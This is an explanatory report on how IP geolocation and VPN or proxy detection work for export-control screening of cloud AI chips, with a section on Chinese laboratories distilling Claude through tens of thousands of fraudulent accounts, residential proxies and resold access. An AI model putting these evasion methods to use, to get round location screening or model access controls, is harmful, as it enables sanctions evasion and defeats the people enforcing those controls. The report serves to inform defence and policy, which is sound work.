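Five regional registries hand out IP addresses in blocks and publish who holds them. Their records include a country code, but APNIC, one of the five, warns that the code refers to the holder's principal office, not to where the holder uses the addresses. If a group based in Beijing uses some of its addresses in Frankfurt, the code may still be China's.

*WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) measured how often address blocks are used somewhere other than where they are registered. Of 62,084 IPv4 blocks, 98.2 per cent were in a region that matched both the registry and the holder's postal address. For blocks from the African registry, the figure was 92.2 per cent. The regions are roughly continent-sized, so a block registered in Germany and used in Turkey would count as a match. In a trial of the method, a block registered to an organisation in Burkina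 Faso contained a server in Ashburn, Virginia.

Network operators can correct the locations recorded for their addresses by publishing a geofeed, a plain text file that lists their prefixes and locations. *A Format for Self-Published IP Geolocation Feeds* (RFC 8805), by Kline, Duleba and colleagues, describes the format. A typical line, `192.0.2.5,US,US-AL,Alabaster,`, gives the address, country, region and city. RFC 8805 allows users to treat a feed as only a hint, and advises them to check that the publisher controls the addresses and to fetch a fresh copy at least weekly.

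Many geofeeds are in poor condition. For *Geoflaw*, Gasser and Beverly (2026) downloaded every geofeed they could find each week from August to November 2026. The feeds covered 1.6 million prefixes. Between 12 and 20 per cent of the links failed each week, and about one file in five broke the format's rules. About 281,000 prefixes appeared in more than one feed, and for 1,249 of them the feeds named different countries. One feed put a prefix in Sydney and another put it in Singapore, while a garbled line in the first probably assigned it to Hong Kong. Feeds that list the same prefix therefore rarely disagree about its country, but comparing them cannot detect a false entry that appears in only one feed.

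Database companies also use routing data. Networks announce to one another which prefixes they can reach, so a company can see when a Malaysian carrier takes over a prefix that a German one used to announce. These announcements identify the network but don't show where the addresses are used. Router names sometimes indicate a location. Gharaibeh, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *A Look at Router Geolocation in Public and Commercial Databases*, found an address whose router name contained "dllstx", for Dallas, Texas, in 2016 and "miamfl", for Miami, the next year.

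Users also contribute corrections, and HostIP, one of five databases compared in *IP Geolocation Databases* (Poese, Uhlig and colleagues, 2011), relied on them for its entries. Internet companies still have no standard way to get a wrong entry fixed, according to *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026), which records a December 2025 meeting of engineers and database companies. Each database company keeps secret how it weighs the evidence, so a provider cannot tell whether "Malaysia" came from a measurement or from a ten-year-old registration.

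### What a delay measurement proves

Delay measurements differ from the other evidence because they rest on a physical limit. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer at a known place sends a short message and gets the reply after t milliseconds, the signal spent at most half that time travelling each way:

maximum distance = (t ÷ 2) × 200 = 100t kilometres

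If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from an address in 4 milliseconds, the device that replied is within 400 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. It could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. If a second computer, in Kuala Lumpur, gets a reply in 0.9 milliseconds, the device is within 90 kilometres of that city and therefore in Malaysia, the only country within that distance.

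A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A computer that takes 30 milliseconds to reply to a message from Singapore could be in Shenzhen or across the street from the sender, because cables take detours and busy routers delay messages. Beverly and colleagues therefore sent three messages from each of 20 computers around the world and used the shortest delay. They tested the method on 91 public servers with published locations. It placed 12 outside the region of the registry that had issued their addresses, and manual checks confirmed all 12.

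Many devices do not reply. Beverly and colleagues chose 112,659 IPv4 addresses that had been likely to respond in the past, and 27 per cent did not reply. A database company may then have to rely on measurements of neighbouring addresses, which helps only if those addresses are in the same place as the device.

The measurement also locates only the device that replies. If an engineer in Shenzhen works through a company gateway in Kuala Lumpur, the 0.9-millisecond reply comes from the gateway. The result correctly locates the gateway but gives no information about how far away the engineer is.

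### Using delay to locate chips

Proposals for finding smuggled chips use the same physics. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In one design, a chip answers a message from a trusted server and signs the answer with a secret key stored in its hardware, so a gateway without the key cannot answer in its place. If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 0.8 milliseconds, it is within 80 kilometres of that server.

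The signature shows which chip sent the reply, while an ordinary reply from a user's IP address doesn't identify the device that sent it. But like Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, this method locates the chip, not the tenant using it.

### How often the country is right

Early tests found that databases identified countries much more accurately than cities. Poese and colleagues obtained the true locations of 357 prefixes (blocks of addresses) from a large European internet company. The databases had the right country for 96 to 98 per cent of the blocks compared, but their positions were often hundreds of kilometres off. Gharaibeh and colleagues tested 16,586 addresses of routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, and the databases had the right country for only 77.5 to 89.4 per cent. Users rarely connect from a router's own address, so these lower figures matter mainly for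 tracing the path of a connection.

Gharaibeh and colleagues also showed that a second database is a weak check on the first. IP2Location's free database and two from MaxMind gave the same wrong location for 2,277 addresses, more than 60 per cent of each database's errors. A likely cause is that all three copied the registry.

The best recent evidence on users' addresses comes from Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*. They compared four databases with 37,302 observations from 175 countries. Some came from small measuring devices that volunteers host at home or at work, and the rest from schools whose coordinates were on file. Each database named the wrong country in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The typical distance error depended heavily on the type of network:

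| Database | Median error, fixed networks | Median error, mobile networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| IP2Location | 3 km | 186 km |
| IPinfo | 8 km | 179 km |
| MaxMind | 13 km | 204 km |
| DB-IP | 16 km | 207 km |

Mobile companies put customers from a wide area behind the same few addresses, but a database gives only one location for each range of addresses. About 70 per cent of the mobile prefixes contained devices more than 100 kilometres apart. For mobile addresses, IP2Location's commercial product had the same median error as its free one, 186 kilometres.

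The figure of 1 per cent is probably too favourable for a cloud provider. Nabi and colleagues excluded any address they saw at more than one site, to remove shared addresses and VPNs, and their devices and schools stay in one place. A test by IPinfo, described in *IP Geolocation and Geofeeds*, had the opposite bias. It used GPS readings from 169 mobile devices in 24 countries and found that the country was right in 84.5 per cent of cases and the city in 29.9 per cent. That sample is small, and IPinfo has an interest in showing that unverified data fail because it sells measurements as an alternative to geofeeds. A provider can expect results near the 1 per cent figure if its customers work from fixed offices, but should expect worse if they often connect by phone.

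Even a 1 per cent error rate would put 2,000 of a service's 200,000 users in the wrong country. Most would appear in a neighbouring country that is also permitted. The errors that matter for screening are those that place users from blocked countries in permitted ones, or the reverse, and none of these studies measured them separately.

A database may also have no location for an address. *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) reports that in August 2025 three of the four companies had a location for more than 92 per cent of 52,784 router addresses, while MaxMind had one for 45.86 per cent. MaxMind gives a radius with each location to express its confidence, but Nabi and colleagues found that the true position was outside that radius 51 per cent of the time.

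### Errors without any attempt to evade

**Leased and resold addresses.** New IPv4 addresses are scarce, so companies buy and rent old ones across borders. Iyengar and colleagues report that some databases can keep placing a block in Asia for weeks or months after an Asian internet company sells it to a European one. Leasing can spread a single holder's addresses across many more countries. Gasser and Beverly found a geofeed from the leasing company Larus that assigned 6,747 prefixes to 114 countries. Nearly all of the prefixes came from the African registry, where only two records pointed to that feed, so a careful database company would have had little authority to use it.

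**Mobile roaming.** A phone abroad usually sends its data through its home operator. An engineer from Singapore visiting Shenzhen therefore appears to be in Singapore, while one from Shenzhen visiting Singapore appears to be in China. A travel SIM card can make a phone appear to be in a third country, because some sellers route all their customers' data through one hub. Near a border, a phone's IP address can also switch between countries even if the phone doesn't cross the border.

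**Satellite links.** A satellite customer's traffic reaches the internet at a ground station that may be in another country. APNIC found that Starlink's geofeed assigned some addresses to Myanmar, although their traffic entered the internet in Singapore. A database built on the feed would return Myanmar, which is in Country Group D:5, while one built on delay measurements might return Singapore. In Nabi and colleagues' data, IP2Location and MaxMind each gave the United States as the location of 167 satellite connections from Fiji.

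It can be hard to tell whether location data for satellite internet are wrong. APNIC's method for estimating internet use gave Starlink about six million users in Yemen, or 59 per cent of the country's total. APNIC thought this extremely unlikely and suspected the cause was passing ships and dishes bought for use in neighbouring countries. It stopped using Starlink's locations for Yemen and 19 other places. Its researchers later re-examined Yemen and became much more confident in Starlink's data, according to a summary alongside APNIC's *Notes from NANOG 97*.

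**Company gateways.** When a multinational's staff all connect through a shared gateway, they all appear to be in the gateway's country, as with the engineer in Shenzhen who appeared to be in Frankfurt. A geofeed can reduce these errors if the company has separate addresses for each office. Google publishes one for its corporate offices, and a cloud provider could ask large tenants to do the same.

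**Territories and codes.** Databases use the two-letter country codes of an international standard, which do not match the territories in export law. Hong Kong and Macau have their own codes, HK and MO. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, and the chip rules add Macau, so a filter that checks only for CN misses both. The United States embargoed Crimea in 2014, but a lookup there may return Ukraine or Russia, depending on the database's policy. A provider needs region or city data to separate Crimea from the rest of Ukraine, and those data are much less reliable than country data.

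**Default locations.** When a database company knows only which country an IP address is in, it may use the country's midpoint as the coordinates. Participants at the workshop described a farm in Kansas that had been listed as the location of millions of IP addresses. A provider that doesn't check how precise the coordinates are could mistake a default for an exact location.

Several of these errors stem from disagreement about what a location means. Iyengar and colleagues list four possibilities: where the user is, where the traffic leaves the network, where the equipment is, and which country's rules apply to the network. Geofeeds have no field for publishers to specify which one they mean.

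### From a lookup to a decision

Location screening uses this uncertain answer to decide whether to block a connection. The provider first has to check the correct address. Large services receive connections through a load balancer, which passes the original address along in a text field. Users can write false addresses into the same field, so the provider should accept only the entry that its own equipment added. It also has to screen IPv6, the newer form of address, or users can avoid the check by switching to it.

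The provider then looks up the address and applies a rule. A deny list blocks certain countries and admits everyone else, including users whose addresses return no country. An allow list admits only named countries, so it refuses those users. Deny lists suit a public service with customers everywhere. An allow list is practical for a tenant with several hundred advanced chips, because the tenant can declare in its contract where its engineers work. If it names Singapore and Germany, a login from Brazil is worth asking about even though Brazil is not under embargo.

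The result need not be a simple yes or no:

- The provider can block the connection. This is quick and needs no staff, but it also shuts out a lawful user whose address is in the wrong row.
- It can ask for proof, such as confirmation from the employer or a location reading from the user's phone. A phone reading requires the user's consent, and a determined user can falsify it.
- It can admit the user and send the case to a reviewer. This avoids interrupting lawful work, but the user keeps access until someone decides.

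If the provider blocks only the login, a job that an engineer started on 800 chips an hour earlier keeps running for the tenant. A rule for large tenants should therefore state who may suspend a running job and how soon a reviewer must look at the case.

The provider should also record why it acted. Besides the address, port and time, it should log the name and date of the database, the country it returned, the version of the rule, the outcome, and any reviewer's reasons. The database date is essential because the country listed for an address can change. Suppose the provider blocked a user in May 2027, and the prefix containing the user's address moved from a Chinese to a Malaysian network that June. An investigator who looks up the address in 2029 will get Malaysia and may think the block was a mistake. The reverse is more dangerous for the provider, because a connection it properly admitted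 may later appear to have come from China.

### Sign-up, login or every request

A provider can run the same lookup at several points, and each leaves a different gap.

| Checkpoint | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | An applicant who connects from a blocked country | Later travel, new staff, a sold account, a reseller's customers |
| Each login | A user who signs in to the console from a blocked country | Access keys, sessions already open, SSH logins to a rented server |
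| Each API request | Use of an access key, or a move during a session | SSH traffic and jobs already running |
| Firewall at the data centre | SSH and other direct connections | Anyone behind a permitted server or gateway |

A location check at sign-up is the weakest kind for a long tenancy, because the person who opens the account may be a sales manager in Singapore who never uses the chips, and the engineers who do may first log in months later. Sanctions authorities have penalised companies that checked location only at sign-up.

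Checking every login catches those engineers if they use the console. But much of the work on a cluster goes through access keys, which let software send requests without a new login. An AWS access key works until somebody disables it, so one created in Singapore in January may be in use in Shenzhen in June. Checking each request would detect the new address.

Frequent checks also repeat the database's mistakes. If a provider handles 100 million requests a day and one in 10,000 gets a blocked country by mistake:

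100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 wrongly blocked requests a day

These would probably come from a small number of people, since someone whose IP address is mapped to the wrong country fails every time. A provider can reduce the harm by reviewing a user's first failure, granting that user a time-limited exception, and recording the reason.

Repeated checks also let a provider compare an account's locations over time. Banks and identity services look for "impossible travel", in which one account appears in two distant countries within a short time. If an account is active in Singapore and an hour later in Frankfurt, about 10,000 kilometres away, one person cannot have made the trip. The account may be stolen or shared, or the user may just have switched on a company VPN. Impossible travel is therefore a reason to investigate, even when neither country is on a deny list.

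SSH connections need separate screening because they bypass the provider's API. The provider can load the address ranges of blocked countries into a firewall in front of the rented servers. A firewall normally drops the connection without explanation, so a lawful user gets no chance to offer proof. The firewall's list also goes out of date as address blocks change hands, so it needs the same regular updates as the database.

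### Why a company's server says little about its staff

Checking the IP address of every request can still miss the user's location, because a request sent through a rented server carries that server's address. Suppose a company's 40 engineers in Shenzhen send their jobs through one rented server in Singapore. Every database correctly places the address in Singapore, and the engineers' own connections appear only in that server's records, which their employer controls.

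Companies choose server locations for price, speed, reliability and local data laws. None of these requires staff nearby, and a company can rent a server in another country within minutes. Many firms also send their cloud traffic through one fixed address so that they can block access from all others, which is good security practice. A provider that treated every such server as suspicious would therefore flag its more careful customers.

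The IP address of a customer's website is even less informative. Many companies place their sites behind a content delivery network, which answers visitors from whichever of its machines is convenient. Some of these networks use anycast, in which machines in many countries share one address. Beverly and colleagues excluded anycast prefixes from their study because these addresses have no single location. A reviewer in London who looks up the website of a Shenzhen company may get an American address and a reply from a machine in London.

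A provider can learn more by checking what type of address a tenant uses before looking up the country. Many database companies label addresses that belong to hosting companies. If a large tenant connects only from such addresses, the provider can ask who logs in to the server at each address and from where, and require the tenant to keep those login records. If a tenant connects from an office with its own internet line, the country in the database is better evidence of where people work, although it does not show the location of people who connect to the office from elsewhere.

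## How VPNs and proxies hide a user's location, and how providers detect them

Even when a geolocation database locates an IP address correctly, the address may belong to a relay, such as a VPN or proxy server, rather than to the user. The provider then learns where the relay connects to the internet, but the user could be in any country. How easily a provider can detect a relay depends partly on who owns it and what network it uses.

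### What each kind of relay leaves in the record

A commercial VPN company runs servers in many countries and sells access to them, with large numbers of customers sharing each server's address. When a customer connects through one of these servers, the cloud provider's access record shows the account, the time and the server's address, which usually belongs to a hosting company. Only the VPN company could supply the customer's own address, and many VPN companies say they don't log it. Commercial VPN servers are the easiest relays to recognise, because anyone can subscribe to the service and write down the addresses it uses.

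A residential proxy routes traffic through someone's home connection or phone. The access record shows what looks like an ordinary broadband customer in, say, Singapore, with no sign that the household is unconnected to the account. Some householders accept payment to share their connection, while others have installed an app or a virus that shares it without their knowledge. In May 2024, American and foreign police shut down one such network, 911 S5, which had used more than 19 million IP addresses. In January 2026, Google took legal action against web domains that controlled another, IPIDEA, and said that more than 550 hacking groups it tracks had used the network in a single week. These actions remove many relays at once, but operators can recruit new households.

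A user can also rent a small server in a permitted country and connect through it. The record again shows a hosting company's address, but only one customer uses it, so it is unlikely to appear on a list of VPN addresses. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the American company Anthropic, describes a bird flu researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its AI model, Claude. The researcher reached Claude through rented servers in the United States and exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks.

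In the last arrangement, the computer that connects is in the permitted country, but somebody abroad sees its screen and controls its keyboard and mouse over the internet. The record correctly shows a local computer on a local connection, but does not show who is using it.

| Relay | What the access record shows | What it hides | What may expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial VPN | A hosting company's address, shared by many customers | The user's own network and country | Lists of known addresses; delay |
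| Residential proxy | A household or mobile customer's address | The same, and that the household is a stranger to the account | An account that keeps changing households; delay |
| Rented server | A hosting company's address with one user | The user's own network and country | Type of network; delay, if the server only forwards traffic |
| Remotely controlled computer | A genuine local computer and connection | The person operating it | Checks on the person and the computer |

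### North Korea's laptop farms

North Korean IT workers have used remotely controlled computers on a large scale. A worker gets a remote job at an American company under a stolen or invented identity. The company mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it running while the worker operates it from abroad. A home that hosts several of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

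On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the searches took place from 21 to 25 September. Prosecutors accuse the two arrested Americans of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states. The department did not tell Greig whether the charges against the two Americans were connected with the Texas searches.

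Earlier cases show that a few helpers can manage many identities. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies. In another case, according to the Justice Department, a man named Didenko managed as many as 871 identities and helped run at least three laptop farms. When a customer disliked the service at the Virginia farm, Didenko was told to send the computer to one in Arizona, which would have looked in an access log like an employee moving house.

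Location screening detects nothing unusual in these cases. *Reputation Radar #16* (2026), by the security company Reput.io, points out that the IP address belongs to a real home, the laptop is the employer's own and its time zone is right. Reput.io's admission that data on the reputation of IP addresses will not find a laptop farm is credible because the company sells such data. The company also reports that the FBI advises employers to combine several weak signals, an approach the FBI calls "identity in depth". These signals include remote-control software that the employer's IT staff did not install and an unexpected keyboard or video-capture device plugged into the laptop.

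A cloud provider can see neither of these, because they are on its customer's laptop. The customer's IT staff can look for them if the customer is being deceived, as the American employers were. But if a Shenzhen company places its own laptops in a Singapore flat so that its engineers appear to work there, the IT staff are part of the arrangement. The provider would have to check the people instead, for example by meeting a large tenant's named administrators and comparing them with their identity documents.

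iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expected the October operation to disrupt the practice only briefly.

### Lists of known relays and types of network

The easiest way to detect a relay is to look up its address in a reputation list. Companies compile these lists by subscribing to VPN services, recording the addresses they use, and adding other addresses that have sent spam or attacks. Checking the list takes no longer than looking up an address's country, and a provider can do both at once.

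*A Multi-Functional Web Tool for Comprehensive Threat Detection Through IP Address Analysis* (2024) describes two further checks. A provider can scan the IP address for open ports that VPN software commonly uses. It can also check whether the user's network messages and browser indicate the same operating system. Operating systems fill in some technical fields of these messages differently, so the messages may indicate Linux while the browser reports Windows. A mismatch can mean that another machine is handling the connection. It can also mean that the user has turned on Apple's iCloud Private Relay, an ordinary privacy feature. By default, Private Relay still gives websites the user's country, so detecting it is very weak evidence of evasion.

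Lists work best when the relays are public. Tor, a free network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers, publishes the addresses where traffic leaves it. Matching against these addresses is highly accurate, according to the same paper, but catches only part of Tor's traffic. VPN companies replace their addresses to escape the lists. Internet companies also reassign home addresses. An address listed because of a virus on one household's computer may later belong to another household, while the first household's new address has no history.

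The type of network is a more stable clue, since a block of addresses that belongs to a hosting company tends to stay with a hosting company. But many lawful firms also connect through hosting companies, and residential proxies are designed to pass this check. To find residential proxies, a provider has to look at an account's addresses over time. Most people working from home use one or two addresses a day. An account that connects from 30 households in different towns in one morning is probably using a proxy service that rotates its relays.

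Many accounts behind one address are weaker evidence. They may belong to one operator, to students at a university, or to strangers whose mobile company makes them share the address. A shared payment card or identical working pattern helps to distinguish a single operator from unrelated users. Anthropic traced one account used to write a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The account's operator had logged in through proxies that a banned group of fake accounts also used. The operator was a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, so even its correct location would not have shown where the person writing the application was.

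### Travel, language and time zones

An impossible-travel alert can expose a user who switches a VPN on and off, but not one who always uses the same relay. It also flags employees whose phones connect directly while their laptops use the company VPN, and a provider will see many more such employees than smugglers. The alert is more useful if the provider first excludes the tenant's known VPN addresses.

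A website can usually read the user's preferred languages and the computer's time zone from the browser. If the IP address is in Brazil but the computer is set to Chinese and to Shanghai time, the provider has reason to ask where the user is. The user may be a Chinese engineer on a business trip who never changed the settings.

These signals are particularly weak in Southeast Asia. China, Singapore and Malaysia are all eight hours ahead of UTC, so engineers in Shenzhen and Singapore start work at the same hour. Only the name of the time zone differs, and anyone can change that setting. Chinese is also an official language of Singapore and common in Malaysia. A provider that treated the use of Chinese as suspicious would send many local customers to a reviewer and learn almost nothing about where they were.

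### Comparing two delays

A provider can get better evidence of a VPN or proxy by timing two replies over the same connection. It sends a basic network message to the user's address and times the reply, then times a reply from the user's own software, such as a web page open in the browser. Without a relay, both replies come from roughly the same place. With a VPN or proxy, the relay can answer the first message, but the second has to travel through the relay to the user and back, so its reply takes longer.

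Suppose a provider in Singapore gets the first reply from a Singapore address in 5 milliseconds and the second in 75:

75 − 5 = 70 milliseconds

The extra 70 milliseconds suggest that the traffic continues well beyond the address. At the speed of light in fibre, the user could be up to 7,000 kilometres from the relay. That range includes Shenzhen, but also Tokyo, Dubai and Sydney, so the delay is evidence of a relay but doesn't identify the user's country.

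Ramesh and colleagues built this comparison into a system called CalcuLatency in 2024. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) summarises their results, reporting that the gap is typically under 50 milliseconds on a direct connection and larger through a proxy. The case of most interest for chip exports, a user in Shenzhen connecting through a relay in Singapore, is close to that threshold. The detour adds at least 26 milliseconds, and real cables and equipment add more, but an engineer with a good connection could still stay below 50. A relay in Frankfurt would be much easier to detect because the detour through Europe is several times longer.

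Lowering the threshold would catch more nearby relays but also wrongly flag more people with slow connections. *Client-Side Web Proxy Detection from Unprivileged Mobile Devices* (2015) addresses this problem on mobile networks, where delay changes with signal strength and congestion. Its method uses repeated measurements and infers a proxy only when the difference in delay exceeds the normal variation. If a phone's delay usually varies by 40 milliseconds, a 30-millisecond difference is not evidence of a proxy. A provider also has to allow for a busy laptop, which may respond slowly even when it is nearby.

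The two replies can't be compared if the first message gets no answer, and many home routers and company firewalls ignore it. The comparison also fails when the software that sends the second reply runs on the relay itself. For example, an engineer who remotely controls a rented server, or a laptop in a laptop farm, uses a browser on that distant machine, so both replies come from there and the gap is small.

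The delay then appears between the person and the machine, where only software on the machine can measure it. In December 2025, Amazon's security chief said the company had caught a North Korean worker partly because keystrokes from the worker's laptop took more than 110 milliseconds to arrive, when tens of milliseconds would have been normal. Amazon could measure the delay because it owned the laptop, but a cloud provider has no similar access to a tenant's machines.

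### VPN servers outside their advertised countries

Delay also shows whether a VPN server is where the VPN company says it is. In 2018, Weinberg and colleagues tested 2,269 servers from seven services and concluded that about a third were definitely outside the advertised country and another third might be. Many were in countries with cheap, reliable hosting, such as Germany and the Netherlands.

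*ICLab* (2019), which describes a system for measuring internet censorship, also tested whether VPN servers were in their advertised countries, because the system needed servers in known places. It measured how long messages took between each server and computers at known locations. It rejected a server if a message would have had to travel faster than 153 kilometres per millisecond to reach the advertised country and return in time. The VPN services advertised servers in 216 countries, of which the study could confirm 55. Its deliberately strict rule rejected about 10 per cent more servers than Weinberg and colleagues' method, and some of those may have been in the right place.

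The practice continued in 2025, when IPinfo tested 20 popular VPN services and found that 17 sent some customers' traffic out through a country other than the advertised one. VPN companies often call these advertised locations "virtual locations", and customers who only want to watch foreign television may not mind.

The country listed for a VPN address may be wrong for both the server and the user. A VPN company in Singapore might label one of its servers there "Vietnam" and publish that label for database companies to copy. If a delay measurement places the server in Singapore, the mismatch is a sign of a VPN, but the customer could be in either country or neither.

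### How barred companies reached American AI models

The best-documented evasion of location screening in AI involves access to finished models, which is much easier to buy than several hundred chips. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

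Anthropic says the laboratories bought access from proxy services that resell Claude. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The numbers were much larger by the summer. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic raised Alibaba's total to over 151 million between May and July. Because the two periods overlap, the increase may include older traffic that Anthropic linked to Alibaba only after June, as well as new traffic.

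Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese laboratories and describes several kinds of relay. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts tied to Alibaba used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. After Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved to a second one. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says that Moonshot used them to send its customers' questions to Claude and present the answers as its own model's work. The people asking the questions were therefore two steps away from the address in Anthropic's log, and did not know they were using Claude.

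Spreading the work over many accounts also kept each one inconspicuous. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, while Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts in 20 days:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 857 exchanges per account per day

400,000 ÷ 1,500 ÷ 20 ≈ 13 requests per account per day

A busy programmer's software might make 857 requests in a day, and an office worker might easily make 13. A per-account request limit would have missed Xiaomi entirely. Anthropic found the campaigns by connecting accounts with each other. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, and details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. IP addresses also helped connect accounts, even when they indicated the wrong country.

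The US government made similar accusations that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory describes a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which get around location restrictions and make users harder to trace. Some companies also bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

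The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, comparing use with the type of subscription, and sharing findings between model companies, cloud platforms and resellers. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. This is riskier for lawful users than a block, because they can complain if they lose access but may never find out why their answers are slightly worse.

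China rejected the advisory. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry called on Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. China's commerce ministry said the claims had no legal basis and that distillation was common practice, including among American companies. It threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

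The commerce ministry is right that developers everywhere use distillation. This defends the training method but doesn't address whether the laboratories used false identities and stolen cards to get the data. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its counts because it has not published the logs. The agencies' advisory broadly supports the accusations but gives few numbers of its own.

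In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the data distillers obtained had fallen by about 90 to 99 per cent. According to Xu's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude's written reasoning, which distillers value most, and trained a classifier to block requests designed to extract it. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack, and given up what it called meaningful revenue.

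These gains came mainly from examining what accounts asked for. A company that rents out chips usually can't do this because it doesn't see its customers' work, but it has far fewer large customers to check. Opening 5,000 accounts with stolen cards is a practical way to get answers from a model, but it would work poorly for assembling a training cluster because the rented servers would have to exchange huge amounts of data. The provider would see from its network traffic that supposedly unrelated customers were working together.

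### Why most flagged VPN users are lawful

Even a good VPN detector can produce mostly false alarms if few customers are barred. Suppose 50 of a provider's 10,000 accounts belong to barred users. A VPN is used by 80 per cent of barred users and 30 per cent of everyone else, and the provider detects 90 per cent of VPN use. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published the real ones for a cloud provider.

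50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 36 barred users flagged

9,950 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 2,690 lawful users flagged

36 ÷ (36 + 2,690) ≈ 1.3 per cent

About one flagged account in 76 (1.3 per cent) is barred, compared with 0.5 per cent of all accounts, so the flag carries some information. But if a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each flagged account, the provider needs about 680 hours to find 36 barred people.

The result depends much more on some inputs than on others:

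| Change to the example | Barred users flagged | Lawful users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36 | 2,690 | 1.3% |
| The provider detects all VPN use | 40 | 2,985 | 1.3% |
| Only 5% of lawful users have a VPN | 36 | 448 | 7.4% |
| 500 accounts are barred, not 50 | 360 | 2,565 | 12.3% |
| Barred users move to residential proxies, and the provider detects only 20% of them | 8 | 2,690 | 0.3% |
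| The provider reviews only accounts that also show a second sign | 22 | 134 | 14% |

A better detector does not raise the share of flags that are correct, because it catches more lawful VPN users and more barred ones in the same proportion. When barred users switch to residential proxies, flagged accounts become less likely to be barred than accounts picked at random.

The last row assumes that a second sign, such as a payment card from a barred country, appears for 60 per cent of the flagged barred users and 5 per cent of the flagged lawful ones. Reviewing the accounts that show both signs takes about 39 hours and finds 22 of the 36 barred users. The calculation works only if the second sign is more than another effect of using a VPN. Impossible travel would be a poor choice because VPNs often cause it.

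### Blocking every VPN or asking about it

Some providers may still prefer to refuse all VPN connections. The rule is inexpensive to enforce, treats everyone alike and needs no reviewers. It stops casual evaders who won't pay for more than a consumer VPN, and it is easy to explain to an investigator. Detecting a VPN and doing nothing is also risky, because the flag might later count as a warning sign that the provider ignored. The risk is much greater if the provider's own staff recommended the VPN.

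In the example, however, the rule would shut out 2,690 lawful customers, or 27 per cent of them, unless they turned their VPNs off. It would stop 36 barred users only until they changed relays. A residential proxy costs more, but the difference hardly matters to a company training a large model. At an illustrative three dollars a gigabyte, downloading a 140-gigabyte model through one costs $420, while renting 800 H100s for an hour at two dollars each costs $1,600. A ban would therefore move the best-funded evaders to relays that are harder for the provider to detect.

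Banning VPNs would hurt security-conscious customers. A company VPN protects staff on hotel and airport networks and gives them all one fixed IP address. If a provider made the company switch the VPN off, its engineers would connect from dozens of homes and hotels. Their access records would show more about where each person was, but the use of a stolen password would be harder to spot among so many addresses.

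Blocking VPNs harms people under censorship more than other users. Where a government blocks foreign AI services or monitors who uses them, a VPN may be the only safe way to connect. A student in such a country who rents one chip is far below the threshold in section 744.24, whatever the student's nationality, so blocking the VPN would cut off the student's access without enforcing that rule. The argument against blocking is weaker where the user's location itself makes the service illegal, as it can under sanctions. Even then, the provider has to weigh the few prohibited users it would stop against the many other users it would turn away.

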